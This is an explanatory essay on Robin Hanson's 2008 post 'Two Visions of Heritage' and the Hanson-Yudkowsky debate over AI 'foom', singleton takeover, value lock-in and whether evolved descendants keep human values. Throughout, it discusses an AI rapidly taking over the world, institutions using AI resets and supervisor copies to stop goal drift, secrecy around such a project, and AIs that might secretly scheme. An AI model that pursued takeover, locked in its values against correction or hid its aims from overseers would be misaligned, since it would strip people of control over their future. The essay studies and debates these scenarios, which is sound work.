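# Robin Hanson's "Two Visions of Heritage": designed successors and evolved descendants

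## The 2008 debate and what the post says

"Two Visions of Heritage" is a short blog post that the economist Robin Hanson published on 9 December 2008, near the end of a long public argument with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson uses "heritage" broadly for what one era hands to the next, from the design of living cells to the habits of an industrial economy. He contrasts two accounts of what the present will hand on to the future. In his own account, abilities, beliefs and values build up and change through competition among a great many descendants, with nobody in charge. In the account he attributes to Yudkowsky, a small team designs an artificial intelligence that takes over the world and forever keeps the values its makers gave it.

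Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, through November and December 2008, in long, almost daily posts. Hanson taught economics at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky worked at the small non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Carl Shulman and James Miller wrote guest posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprinted the exchange with a selection of the comments. Haggstrom (2013), writing about the 730-page volume, took its core topic to be the likelihood of an "intelligence explosion". In that scenario, an AI that is better than people at designing AIs builds a still better one, which does the same, and within weeks or even hours this process produces a machine able to take over the world.

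The debaters called such a rapid rise "foom". A seed AI is an AI built to improve its own design. Yudkowsky borrowed the term "singleton" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It means a single decision-maker at the top of the world order, with no rival able to challenge it. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for a very powerful AI whose goals are reliably good for people.

### How fast, and how local

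Hanson began on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until it can burst out and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood very early that computers could help people build better computer tools, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

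Yudkowsky answered that an AI can rework its own ability to make improvements. He argued that humans took over the planet with brains similar in design to a chimpanzee's, so modest changes in a mind's design can have enormous effects.

In "What Core Argument?", posted on 10 December, the day after the heritage post, Hanson guessed that an AI would need over twenty orders of magnitude of growth in capability to go from unimportant to world-conquering in roughly a week, which he found incredible. A factor of $10^{20}$ is about sixty-six doublings (Hanson wrote sixty), or one every two and a half hours for seven days. He explained in the comments that by capability he meant something like economic output. He reasoned there that the world holds nearly $10^{10}$ people, so whatever overpowers them must be about ten orders of magnitude bigger than one person, and the AI presumably starts out far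 below one person.

Yudkowsky said that twenty orders of magnitude in a week did not sound right, except perhaps at the end, once the AI had nanotechnology. He pictured some number of years to bring the AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude, then nanotechnology and further growth. The next day he added that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years.

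The figure of a week came from Yudkowsky. On 8 December he had defended it as a long time for a machine, enough for a population of 2 GHz processor cores to carry out about $10^{15}$ operations one after another. The next day he wrote that an AI that fooms at all would probably do so in either less than a week or more than a century. Hanson added the twenty orders of magnitude. They measure output, whereas much of Yudkowsky's case was about the quality of thinking, so the two were partly arguing about different things.

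Hanson also expected rapid change. He thought historical trends pointed to a transition, sometime in the next century and lasting several years, to global growth two or three orders of magnitude faster than today's. He guessed that the economy would then double every week to month. Scott Alexander's retrospective, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes him as expecting "a gradual affair", like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolutions. That is a fair description of the mechanism, many people improving many technologies, but it can mislead about the pace. Hanson doubted that a single project could race ahead of all the others, a point the debaters called locality.

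Locality, in turn, depended on a distinction that Hanson drew on 7 December between a system's content, which is its many small, modular features, and its architecture, which is its most important and least modular ones. If AIs improve mainly by gaining content, and developers share standards and copy from each other, the whole industry may advance quickly without any one firm leaving the rest behind. If they improve mainly through better architecture, a team with the right insights might pull away. Hanson calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million, which he called "nowhere near enough". He also said that in the AI research he had looked at, he saw a few architectures being reused with far too little content.

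### How speed turned into heritage

The word heritage first came up in a point about engineering. In the comments to a post of 6 December, Yudkowsky suggested that a human baby was just raw data going into the right architecture. Hanson replied that a baby also carries a great deal of genetic information about which patterns to look for, and that adults direct its attention and simply tell it things. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need some built-in assumptions, but he expected to need fewer. Hanson thought that would not get him far, and that the builder of an AI would have to find a way to inherit big chunks of "the vast human content heritage".

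Two days later, Yudkowsky tried to explain the disagreement in a post titled "True Sources of Disagreement". He started from the idea that when two people who both mean to be rational keep disagreeing, the real reasons are probably ones that neither has yet managed to state. He guessed that Hanson filled his models with black boxes, agents much like humans but cheaper and more numerous, while he himself wanted to open the box, enlarge the brain inside it and redesign its software. Another likely source he named was Hanson's habit of calling Friendly AI development "total war" and its result "a God to rule us all". Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson must be picturing an outcome very different from the one he had in mind.

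Hanson replied with two posts on 9 December. One defended economists' simple models. The other was "Two Visions of Heritage", which he described in its comments as an attempt to follow Yudkowsky's suggestion and look deeper for the core of the disagreement.

### Hanson's own vision

In Hanson's account, our main inheritance from the past is a stock of innovations in the design of cells and bodies, in the design of human minds, and in the ways people have hunted, farmed and manufactured. Most of this is content, which competition produces and which accumulates steadily within architectures that change only occasionally. Much of his argument depends on his further claim that this content implicitly contains both beliefs and values. An example not in the post is a farming custom that carries both a belief about when the rains come and an attitude to thrift. Farmers who copy the custom get both,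 whether or not anyone judged the attitude on its merits.

Older layers of heritage grow more slowly than newer ones, so people switch to newer layers when they can, as they did when farming replaced hunting. Hanson thought the next switch might come within a century, when people might move from biological brains to manufactured hardware. They would become what he calls ems, or whole-brain emulations, each a particular human mind running as software. Ems would rely much less on the heritage of biology, hunting and farming, but still heavily on that of the human mind and of industry. Later, someone could make AIs by moving the content of minds into new architectures, so AI too would inherit old content. Values would keep changing throughout, as Hanson thinks they always have.

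On this view, people today have a modest role. They should mostly avoid disasters, so that the accumulated content survives, and add to it. With luck they will also pass on "an architectural change or two". Some might escape biological death by becoming ems and survive as "ancients" at the margins of a far richer world, where Hanson expected limited property rights to bring them enough to live on.

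### The vision he gives Yudkowsky

In the other account, a blind, indifferent and prolific creator, evidently natural selection, eventually makes creators who can see and love. One team of geniuses at designing minds, "probably alive today", then finds an architecture for a seed AI. The AI grows suddenly, with little warning or outside help, until it takes over the world. If the team members are wise, they also understand love well enough to make an AI that forever loves what they want it to love.

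The AI works everything out afresh from its architecture and raw data, so it has little need of the heritage of biology, human minds and culture. All of that heritage can then disappear, more thoroughly than in the biblical flood, except for the team's architecture and loves. The heritage of the universe is then a singleton that makes whatever it loves, never wavering if its makers were wise, but turning the universe into a vast random horror if they were not. Other heritages may survive if the makers told the AI to love them, and Hanson supposes they would probably tell it to love themselves, their descendants, their associates and their values.

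The old question of architecture against content concerns what an AI needs in order to become powerful, which is separate from what it would keep once it had power. An AI might learn everything it knows from human culture and still not keep human values. It is also possible that an AI that started from nearly nothing would preserve all of that culture because its makers had asked it to. Hanson allows for the second case in his sentence about other heritages, but he does not mention the first. So even if he was right that no AI becomes powerful without a great deal of inherited content, it would not follow from this alone that the AI also inherits human values.

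### What the biblical voice is for

Hanson tells his own story in textbook terms such as processes, levels and content. He begins the rival story with the words "In the Beginning" and ends it with God. In his closing paragraph, he contrasts a "dry account" of small individuals shaped by impersonal competition with a grand saga in which everything depends on a few "mythic heroes". He then asks how one even begins to compare the two.

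Hanson uses the scripture to make readers suspicious of their own excitement. If a forecast resembles a creation myth, people may find it compelling more because of that resemblance than because of the evidence. He stated this argument openly only on 15 December, after Yudkowsky had asked him what he would do with unlimited power. Hanson replied with a scene of a dozen people around a magic ring, then remarked that it was a very dramatic story and that people are therefore biased to overestimate its likelihood. He had made related points earlier. On 7 December he called Yudkowsky's scenario "quite flattering to Einstein wannabes", and on the same day as the heritage post he wrote about the human tendency to take a tragedy more seriously when there is a culprit.

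This argument gives a believer a modest reason to be less confident, but it has no bearing on whether architecture matters more than content, which Hanson himself thought was near the center of the dispute. It also applies to both sides. Yudkowsky had already noted the "distinctly economic zeitgeist" of Hanson's models, and an economist may find a world of competing traders as appealing as a theorist of minds finds a world decided by one brilliant design. Much of the drama also comes from how a vision is told. In Hanson's own vision, people shed their bodies and some of them never die, and a less restrained writer could have made that sound religious.

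Hanson had summarized the same position in plain words on 30 November, in a post called "Stuck In Throat". In that summary, a stupid AI makes itself smarter, slowly at first and then very fast. Nobody can contain it, and its behaviour while weak reveals little about its goals when strong. So if nobody can stop all the other attempts, the only reasonable strategy is to be first with a friendly one. This version is the best check on the rhetoric because it leaves out the imagery of God and the flood and is easier to argue with.

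It also differs in substance. In November the friendly AI was to want "something carefully chosen to be as reasonable as possible". By 9 December it was to love whatever the team wanted, and probably the team's own friends and relations. That is a much less flattering aim to attribute to someone, and the grand style makes the change easy to miss. Hanson also glosses "singleton" as "i.e., a God to rule us all", but Yudkowsky had explained that the term would cover a federated world government with its own military, or a galactic operating system under the control of an 80% majority vote.

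Still, Hanson's pastiche, with its blind creator and seeing creators, is close to a creation story in Yudkowsky's post of the day before. In that story, the first replicator arose by pure chance and a human mind was "born entirely of evolution". Yudkowsky wrote that the world had "shattered" twice and that he could not believe it would fail to do so a third time. On 10 December Hanson compared the effect of such passages to a Monty Python sketch in which a woman agrees to give up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. Yudkowsky did not deny that he told himself a dramatic story, but he said Hanson had the wrong one. In Yudkowsky's version, the danger is that every idea the designers come up with is mistaken, and nobody fights a last battle of good against evil.

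### A universe "as it is"

In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint under the post, Yudkowsky first responded that he did not think it represented his views "even poorly". He did not say there what was wrong with it, and instead asked about changing values and property in Hanson's half. Two days later he gave his corrections in a list of his positions, which he labelled a reply to the post. Hanson, meanwhile, offered to correct any errors Yudkowsky pointed out. He also said that his own half described a universe "as it is", not the one he wanted.

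Disliking the future Hanson predicts does not refute his forecast, and Hanson has not shown that anyone ought to welcome that future. He had said much the same about a week earlier in the comments on Yudkowsky's post *Singletons Rule OK*, where he wrote that he "really wasn't trying to lay out a moral position", apart from a mild horror at encouraging total war. He also granted in that thread that people might want a singleton if they could choose what kind. The heritage post is mostly prediction, though Hanson's use of the words "disasters" and "lucky" shows that he would like the accumulation to continue.

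Yudkowsky predicted that some AI would foom and that by default the result would be terrible, and he proposed to do something about it. The post therefore compares one forecast with another that came with a plan. Hanson mostly disputed Yudkowsky's forecast, though he also warned several times that the rest of the world would treat any announced plan to build a world-conquering AI as an act of war. Yet on 15 December he told Yudkowsky that he approved of him working on such plans, even if the chance of needing them was rather small. He objected that if enough people overestimated that chance, the scenario would draw too much attention away from other important ones.

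## The designed successor and value lock-in

Hanson's heritage post describes an AI that "forever loves" what its makers want it to love. People who worry about such an outcome today call it value lock-in, meaning that one set of values comes to govern the future and can no longer be changed. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most careful definition. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Shulman is the Carl Shulman who wrote guest posts in 2008.) Under this definition, global value lock-in happens at a certain time if, before then, powerful actors might end up with many different values, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to adopt any from outside it.

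This defines lock-in by how predictable the future has become, which is slightly different from defining it as a state that nobody can leave. The difference matters, as the philosopher William MacAskill explains in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Suppose the people in power could change their minds at any time but never will. They can leave their current state, yet this is one of the main cases people mean by lock-in.

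It also matters what stays fixed. An AI might enforce reverence for one religion for a million years, which would fix a particular value. It might instead make sure that people always settle things by vote, which would fix a procedure but leave the results open. Or the same ruler might stay in charge, which would fix who holds power. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, though he could still change his policies. MacAskill cares most about values, and he counts any method they contain for their own revision as part of them.

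### What the designed AI would keep

On 11 December 2008, Yudkowsky answered the heritage post with *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions. An AI's values become fixed in both the outcome he feared and the one he wanted, which confirms part of Hanson's description.

In the default case, researchers with shallow insight build an AI that becomes able to improve itself. It does so haphazardly at first, and some of the improvements may shift its values. Eventually it is smart enough to guarantee that further changes to its design won't change its values, and it keeps whatever values it has at that point forever. In the desired case, researchers with deep insight build an AI that has this guarantee from the start and could modify itself a billion times without losing it. The guarantee covers the standard the AI uses to choose its actions, not the results of those actions. For example,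 a chess program with this guarantee would still try to checkmate its opponent after any number of rewrites, but it could still lose the game.

Hanson was wrong about whose values would be locked in. Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers should not give the AI a bag of things they happen to think are good, like libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. He called this the first, middle and last thing he says about Friendly AI. Under his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI would work out what humanity would want on reflection and act where those wants agree. His personal favourite future was one in which a superintelligence sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background and finally shuts itself down, but he said he was barred from programming that in, too.

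CEV might also be temporary. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI should replace itself with whatever new code had the most coherent support among humanity's considered wishes. A commenter under *What I Think, If Not Why* added that CEV would run for a while without acting on the world in any significant way before writing this replacement. By default, and if anything went wrong, the replacement would silently shut down and wipe the system. In the desired case, then, the AI keeps its procedure fixed only until it produces an answer, and that answer determines what stays fixed afterward. Hanson's "forever" accurately describes the disaster Yudkowsky feared, but it applies to the outcome he wanted only if humanity, on reflection, would want something permanent.

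### "But it is still a love"

In an exchange that he and Yudkowsky reprinted, Hanson replied that he understood people can express their loves at various levels. A man can love Suzy, or kind and funny women in general, or whichever woman a panel of judges selects. Similarly, Yudkowsky wanted an AI that loves the choices of a process that considers the wants of many people. Hanson granted that this might well be a superior love, but said that it was still Yudkowsky's, and that many people would see an attempt to put the world under its control as an act of war against them.

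Yudkowsky thought "love" was the wrong word because it suggests valuing a thing directly. He said he did not like seeing everyone's considered wishes carried out in the way other people like cookies, but was trying to be fair. He argued that a man who offers to cut a pie three ways behaves better than one who grabs all of it, even though the offer shows that he values fairness. Otherwise, he added, one might as well call George Washington a tyrant who wanted democracy.

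Hanson is right that no procedure is neutral. Someone has to decide whose wants count, how much reflection to imagine and how much agreement is enough, and different decisions could produce very different futures. Yudkowsky more or less concedes this when he says that the man with the pie values fairness. But this point does little to defend "Two Visions of Heritage", in which the makers tell their AI to love the makers, their descendants and their associates. We distinguish between people who share and people who grab, even though both act on values of their own.

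The pie example does not answer the charge of war, which is a prediction about how other people would react and could be true even if the plan were perfectly fair. Three people at a table can see the slices, but a government that learns that a private team is about to switch on a world-controlling AI cannot see what is in the code and has little reason to trust what the team says about it. One reader suggested that CEV already deals with this, because the AI would destroy itself if enough people objected strongly enough. That might reassure someone who already trusts the AI to work as its makers say, but it gives nobody else a reason not to attack.

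Hanson pointed out that if a foom took two years and the AI was visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping security for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of". That may be true, but if security means secrecy, the comparison with the pie gets worse, because the other two people no longer know that anyone is cutting it.

### The ring of power

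Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 15 December in the post "Not Taking Over the World". He asked Hanson to imagine having unlimited power that he could use with perfect precision and no side effects. This was meant to remove excuses, since a person with such power cannot plead that he had to restrain his enemies or that he wanted to help but couldn't. Even doing nothing is a choice, because it leaves the sick and the poor as they are.

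In his reply about the magic ring, Hanson said plainly that he would take it if no deal was possible, someone else was about to grab it and he thought he would use it better. He accepted that others might consider this an act of war and kill him before he reached it. Once he had the ring, he would think very carefully and seek advice. Yudkowsky called that an evasion and asked what Hanson would advise if the economist Tyler Cowen had the ring. Hanson said he would advise "no sudden moves". He also asked whether they could put off thinking about the problem until it arose, because preparing an answer for something so unlikely took a great deal of effort.

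This leaves little of the moral disagreement. In the situation Yudkowsky feared, Hanson would take power to keep it from someone worse, then leave the question of how to use it to a process of thought and consultation, which is not far from CEV. Hanson wanted to do the careful thinking after taking power, while Yudkowsky thought it had to be part of the AI's design, because he expected the first AI that fooms to act on whatever standard it already had. Most of their remaining disagreement is about how likely any of this is.

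### Goals that stay put

Lock-in mainly requires that the goals stay the same and that no rival be able to displace whoever holds them.

Storing an AI's goal is easier than keeping it stable as the AI learns. If an institution keeps many copies of the relevant data, the chance that random damage corrupts most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. But an AI has to learn to act competently, and if its values are spread through its habits of thought, as people's seem to be, learning may shift them even when the hardware works perfectly.

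In 2008 Yudkowsky wanted the AI to guarantee each change it made to itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman instead describe an institution that keeps checking its AIs for drift. When a hard case comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of its original AI, which has had no chance to drift, and tells it only what it needs to know. Better still, it starts several copies and gives each the facts in a different order, to see whether the order changes the verdict. Fresh copies also supervise the AIs that have been at work for longer, which the institution regularly resets to an earlier state. MacAskill compares consulting the original AI in this way to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. If a certain argument keeps changing the AIs' minds, a sufficiently cautious institution can keep them away from it. At the extreme, it could stop philosophical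 and even technological development altogether.

*AGI and Lock-in* concludes that human-level AI would more likely than not be enough for an institution to eliminate practically all the internal drift it wanted to. The argument assumes that someone has worked out how to give an AI the intended goals, and it leaves open the possibility that some source of drift has escaped notice.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), his review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson questions whether AGI would lock in values. He points out that living forever does not make anyone's values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Software is immortal too, and it "consistently rots". He also doubts that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module where nothing else could disturb them.

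This is a good objection to inferring stable values from long life alone. It has less force against the scheme of resets and supervisors, which does not need a separate module for values. The scheme could also let an institution wake its founders and ask them what they meant, which no city has ever been able to do. But an institution that checks every new idea through layers of supervisors, and forbids some ideas entirely, will tend to fall behind one that doesn't. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman partly rely on this not mattering. They note that a dominant institution could use slow and inefficient alignment methods, because it could stop anyone else from running AIs without them. So goals are easiest to keep stable once one institution is already dominant.

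### An end to competition

In a 2008 comment under Yudkowsky's list, a reader named Phil Goetz asked why the AI's values would freeze, and whether it was because there would be no more competition. If so, he asked, why not plan for an ecology of competing AIs that never turns into a singleton? Another reader replied that this would only add randomness.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, sets out what it would take to end the competition. He calls a future evolutionary if competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Farming is his historical example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over territory. Nobody picked this outcome. Assadi sees three things that might prevent a future like it:

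- a world government that bans practices which bring an advantage but which people don't want;
- agreements among states or other powers that are strong enough to do the same;
- a large advantage of defence over attack, so that a community can ignore what its competitors are doing.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable unless there is a world government, strong agreements, or a defensive advantage, then the chance that none of the three occurs is a lower bound on the chance of such a future. Suppose someone gives a world government a 50% chance, strong agreements a 50% chance if there is no world government, and defensive advantage a 50% chance if there is neither. The lower bound is then $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5$, or 12.5%. The true figure could be much higher, because a world government might exist and still allow competition to continue.

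Hanson wrote in his review that, of the scenarios MacAskill points to, only foom seems remotely capable of producing a takeover, and Hanson doubts foom. But several of these routes require much less than a foom, so doubts about foom alone don't justify dismissing lock-in. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. A similar acceleration might take a country that starts at 15% to something like 95%, unless its rivals speed up at nearly the same time. Writing for Forethought, MacAskill adds a route in which neither side wins. Two powers could sign a treaty and build their armies and police from AIs that verifiably obey it, which could bind both powers indefinitely. This would require reading an AI's goals from its internal workings much better than anyone could when he wrote.

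It is also unclear whether competition between AIs would continue to shape their values. The simple argument that it would is that some values help agents win. For example, an agent that likes hard work will tend to outdo one that likes leisure. The usual answer is that a patient agent can copy the hard worker's strategy, gather resources, and use them later for what it really cares about. An agent's values would then not affect how well it competes, so the initial mix of values could last even with many agents around.

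This answer leaves out a competitive disadvantage. An agent that wants its values to survive has to make sure that its successors share them. An agent that is happy with almost any successor can redesign itself more recklessly, which may put it ahead. Yudkowsky's desired AI would face the same pressure if it had equals, since it has to check every change it makes. In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith took up the more general worry that good values might be at an inherent disadvantage. How much the need to check successors matters depends on how easy checking becomes, which nobody knows yet. It would matter least to a singleton, which has no outside rivals.

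Competition could also end in fixed values without anyone taking over. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson says that in a stable universe, decentralized competition might eventually select the fittest values and make them the most common. Assadi describes a similar case, in which technology stops advancing and whatever practices are then advantageous stay dominant. These cases complicate the contrast in the heritage post, where Hanson said that beliefs and values should continue to change as heritage accumulates. That change may continue only while there are new conditions to adapt to.

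Hanson worries more about MacAskill's proposed remedy for value lock-in than about the problem it is meant to solve. MacAskill's book recommends a "long reflection", perhaps centuries long, in which humanity works out what is good before doing anything irreversible, and it favours some limits on competition in the meantime. Hanson answers that any central power strong enough to enforce this could freeze values itself. He only guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under open competition, but the danger is real. MacAskill acknowledges a version of it in his "lock-in paradox", in which people may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

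### Successors that change their minds

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, but only AIs whose values shift as they think about moral arguments. This more recent proposal fits neither of Hanson's visions. Bentham's Bulldog compares the handoff to representative democracy, in which voters also hand power to others. The handoff could happen gradually, for instance by giving political rights to digital minds, which might come to greatly outnumber people.

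Unlike Hanson's descendants, these AIs would be designed, but their designers would not want them to keep the values they started with. Bentham's Bulldog makes "no lock-in" a condition of the handoff, along with strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming and a record of good decisions when less was at stake. If there are moral truths, the AIs should look for them and act on them. If there are none, they should decide like a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to how many people would accept it on reflection.

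The parliament closely resembles CEV. The search for moral truth differs because it might lead to conclusions that people would never accept. Bentham's Bulldog admits this and suggests a deal in which current human values govern nearby space while the AIs pursue the greatest value farther away.

Even this scheme has to lock in the AIs' willingness to change their minds for good reasons and only for good reasons. That is hard to check from outside, because an AI whose values have improved through reflection may look much like one whose values have drifted, especially to people who can't follow its arguments. The essay's test of surveying professional philosophers would help only while the philosophers can follow those arguments. The proposal also needs some protection from competition. AIs that act on their moral conclusions could lose ground to others that don't, and the essay warns that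 competition might squander the resources of space.

### Developers and their models in late 2026

No developer has a clear lead in publicly available models. That seems closer to Hanson's industry of firms copying from each other than to one project leaving everyone behind. But it leaves out the stronger models that the leading companies have not released. A close race now is also weak evidence about what would happen if an AI improved itself as fast as Yudkowsky thought possible, because even a few weeks would then be a long lead.

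Training can change a model's values, or at least its behaviour, but not reliably. Good behaviour learned in one kind of situation may not carry over to others. Bentham's Bulldog wrote in June 2026 that current AIs lack consistent, stable preferences, and would not hand decisions to them until they have some. These problems concern how well people can put values into today's models. A far stronger AI that could check its own redesigns might keep its values perfectly, including ones that nobody meant to give it. Yudkowsky's default case begins with an AI acquiring such unintended values.

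## Whether evolved descendants would keep anything we value

In Hanson's own vision, no designer can give the future the wrong goals, but values never stop changing. Yudkowsky asked Hanson why this did not upset him. In the comments they reprint under the heritage post, Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson would regard any change in values as an overwhelming disaster, and what would be good about a future in which almost nobody shared Hanson's values. Hanson had predicted that later beings would refuse to honour a legal system that gave most income to a few ancients, and Yudkowsky also asked how a poor majority of AIs would replace it.

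### A future that few people today would like

Yudkowsky's argument about values runs roughly as follows:

1. How good a future is, by your lights, depends on how much it contains of what you value.
2. Valuable things mostly exist because someone who values them makes them or looks after them.
3. If values keep changing, very few agents in the far future will share yours.
4. That future will therefore contain very little that you value, unless nearly any agent would produce some good things anyway.
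5. If there are no such things, the future is empty of value, and we should take almost any risk to prevent it.

Step 2 is only implicit in the comment, but Yudkowsky argued for it seven weeks later in *Value is Fragile*. The conclusion depends on the condition in step 5, and Yudkowsky was asking Hanson to name some good things that would survive.

Hanson, who said he was describing the universe and not recommending it, replied with an example of how values might change. Ems might be only "mildly upset at death" if many other recent copies of them were still alive. He could understand that, and it didn't seem terrible to him.

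In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), Hanson expects most ems to be copies that do one short task and then end. Suppose an em makes a copy of itself at nine to write a report, and the copy ends at noon. The original carries on, and only three hours of memories are lost. An em who doesn't mind this may value life as much as anyone does today, because so little is lost when the copy ends. The example is easy to accept for that reason, but it is a poor test of whether ems would keep our values, since this em's values may not have changed. It would be harder to accept ems who didn't mind losing a copy that had lived apart for twenty years, or even the last copy. Competition might favour such ems, because employers would find it easier to use copies of people who don't dread ending.

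Hanson gave Yudkowsky an example and named one change he would accept. He did not say which changes he would reject, or name anything good that would still exist when almost nobody wanted it.

### Ten times as much, or nothing

He could have answered that a few agents with the right values might be enough. Growth can make up for a very large change in values, though not for a complete one. For example, if a future society had 1,000 times today's resources and spent 1% of them on things you value, it would contain 10 times as much of what you value as the present does, even if all of today's resources go to such things. If it spent nothing on them, it would contain nothing you value, however rich it was.

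Even a small overlap between our values and those of evolved descendants also weakens the case for taking almost any risk to build a Friendly AI. Suppose a successful Friendly AI would produce 1,000 units of value and a failed one would produce none. Any chance of success is worth taking if the alternative is an empty future, but the chance must be better than 1% if the alternative is worth 10 units. That threshold is still low, but it rises once you count the people alive today, whom a failed attempt might kill.

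These sums assume that half of what you value is worth about half as much as all of it. Yudkowsky denies this in *Value is Fragile*. He imagines a mind with almost every human value except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind has the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious and so can't enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this is possible. He claims that there is more than one value whose loss alone could ruin everything, though he doesn't think every loss would.

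If we score variety, contact with reality and consciousness from 0 to 1, we can compare adding their values with multiplying them. A future that has 1,000 times the resources but entirely lacks one of the three is worth about 667 times the present if each contributes a third of the value separately, but nothing if we multiply the scores. Partial losses are also much worse under multiplication. If each score is 0.1, the product is 0.001, so a thousandfold growth in resources only brings the total value back to where it started.

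It therefore matters how the 1% in the first illustration is distributed. If 1% of inhabitants share all your values and control 1% of resources, the future is still worth 10 times the present, but it may be worth nothing if every inhabitant shares most of your values and lacks the same essential one. This gives Hanson's crowd of descendants some advantage over a flawed singleton, because different lineages will probably lose different values. But competition might push them all to lose the same one. For example, if consciousness turned out to be an inefficient way to get work done, every lineage might give it up.

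Yudkowsky argues that competition would not preserve boredom as humans feel it. An agent that never tries anything new will miss better options, but an efficient agent explores only as much as it needs to, then repeats the best thing it has found. He attributes the human wish for novelty for its own sake to the peculiarities of how we evolved. His argument is about the vast majority of possible agents that maximize some goal, so it is more worrying for an AI with badly chosen goals than for ems, who start out as copies of people.

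Hanson commented that he had read all the posts behind the essay and still disagreed with its grand conclusion. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky gave a medium probability that an evolved alien species would have something like human boredom, and a low probability that a runaway AI with the wrong goals would. If aliens have a fair chance of sharing boredom with us, our own descendants should have a better chance, at least for a while. But Yudkowsky thinks a good future needs "detailed reliable inheritance" of human values, and Hanson describes nothing that would keep the inheritance reliable over a very long series of small changes.

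The ancients might keep some of those values alive. They would still want much of what people want today, and if they had money they could pay others to provide it, even others who didn't want those things themselves. Hanson could therefore have told Yudkowsky that the good things in the future he describes include whatever the ancients can afford, provided others let them keep their property.

### Which old claims survive

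In the heritage post, Hanson imagines a few consortiums that own every word or concept and charge for each use. He says we have no such system partly because nobody would enforce it, and he expects that nobody would enforce a future system that grants most income to a few ancients either. But he thinks later beings would probably enforce limited rights, such as those to land or sunlight, because they need such rights to keep the peace among themselves.

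Hanson does not spell out the incentives, but they are easy to reconstruct. If ancients receive 90% of all income, everyone else can become ten times richer by abolishing their claims, which may well be worth a fight. If ancients receive 0.001%, everyone else gains only about 0.001% by abolishing their claims, and then has to worry that their own property will be taken next.

Even such a tiny share could be worth a great deal. If the economy doubled 20 times, for example, it would be about a million times its original size ($2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$), and 0.001% of it would be about ten times the whole original economy. Hanson guessed that the economy would double every week to month in the next era. At that pace, 20 doublings would take about five to twenty months.

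For this to work, the ancients must reinvest enough of their income to keep their share of the world's wealth from shrinking. Necessities must also stay cheap. If ems want the same land that grows the ancients' food, its price might rise as fast as the economy grows. Then 0.001% of the world's wealth would buy only about 0.001% of its land, however much the economy had grown. That is some 1,500 square kilometres, a little less than Greater London, which might be enough for a few thousand ancients but not for eight billion.

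Hanson discusses this kind of problem in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. He grants that richer newcomers can outbid people for scarce things, such as sea views, and notes that most horses could not earn their keep once cars replaced them. He thinks modest savings now and secure property rights later could still support many surviving descendants.

People have long tried to control their property after death, which gives us some evidence about how later generations treat old claims. In *Ancestor Worship is Efficient*, Hanson calculates that nearly risk-free returns of 9% a year between 3000 BC and 1350 AD would have multiplied a sum by more than $10^{162}$, which no economy could pay. If the living had left dead people's funds alone to grow, those funds would have come to dominate the world economy and pushed interest rates down. Instead, the living refuse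 to enforce many such arrangements. English common law, for example, has a rule against perpetuities, which limits how long a will can control property. Hanson regrets this refusal, but it fits his prediction that later people won't honour overbearing claims.

Modest claims have a less comforting record. A commenter under Hanson's post quotes a fellow of New College, Oxford, which William of Wykeham founded in 1379 largely so that its members would pray for his soul. He provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers. The college has survived for more than six centuries and still has its choristers. But by the time the fellow wrote, it had one chaplain, no clerks and only two prayers a year for Wykeham, and it had taken no rebellion against him to bring this about. Ancients would be in a better position because they would still be alive to object.

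In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson suggests contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve specific loyalties. He thinks this is easier and safer than trying to prove that no later generation will ever acquire values its elders dislike. He also says there are many successful precedents, but Wykeham tried something very similar.

### A country to retire in

Hanson told Yudkowsky he would consider writing a post about rebellion against legacies. The book of their debate contains no such post, but he took up much of the subject in 2009 in "Prefer Law to Values". He had just attended a workshop where most of the experts agreed that future robots must have the right values, and he thought they were missing something more important.

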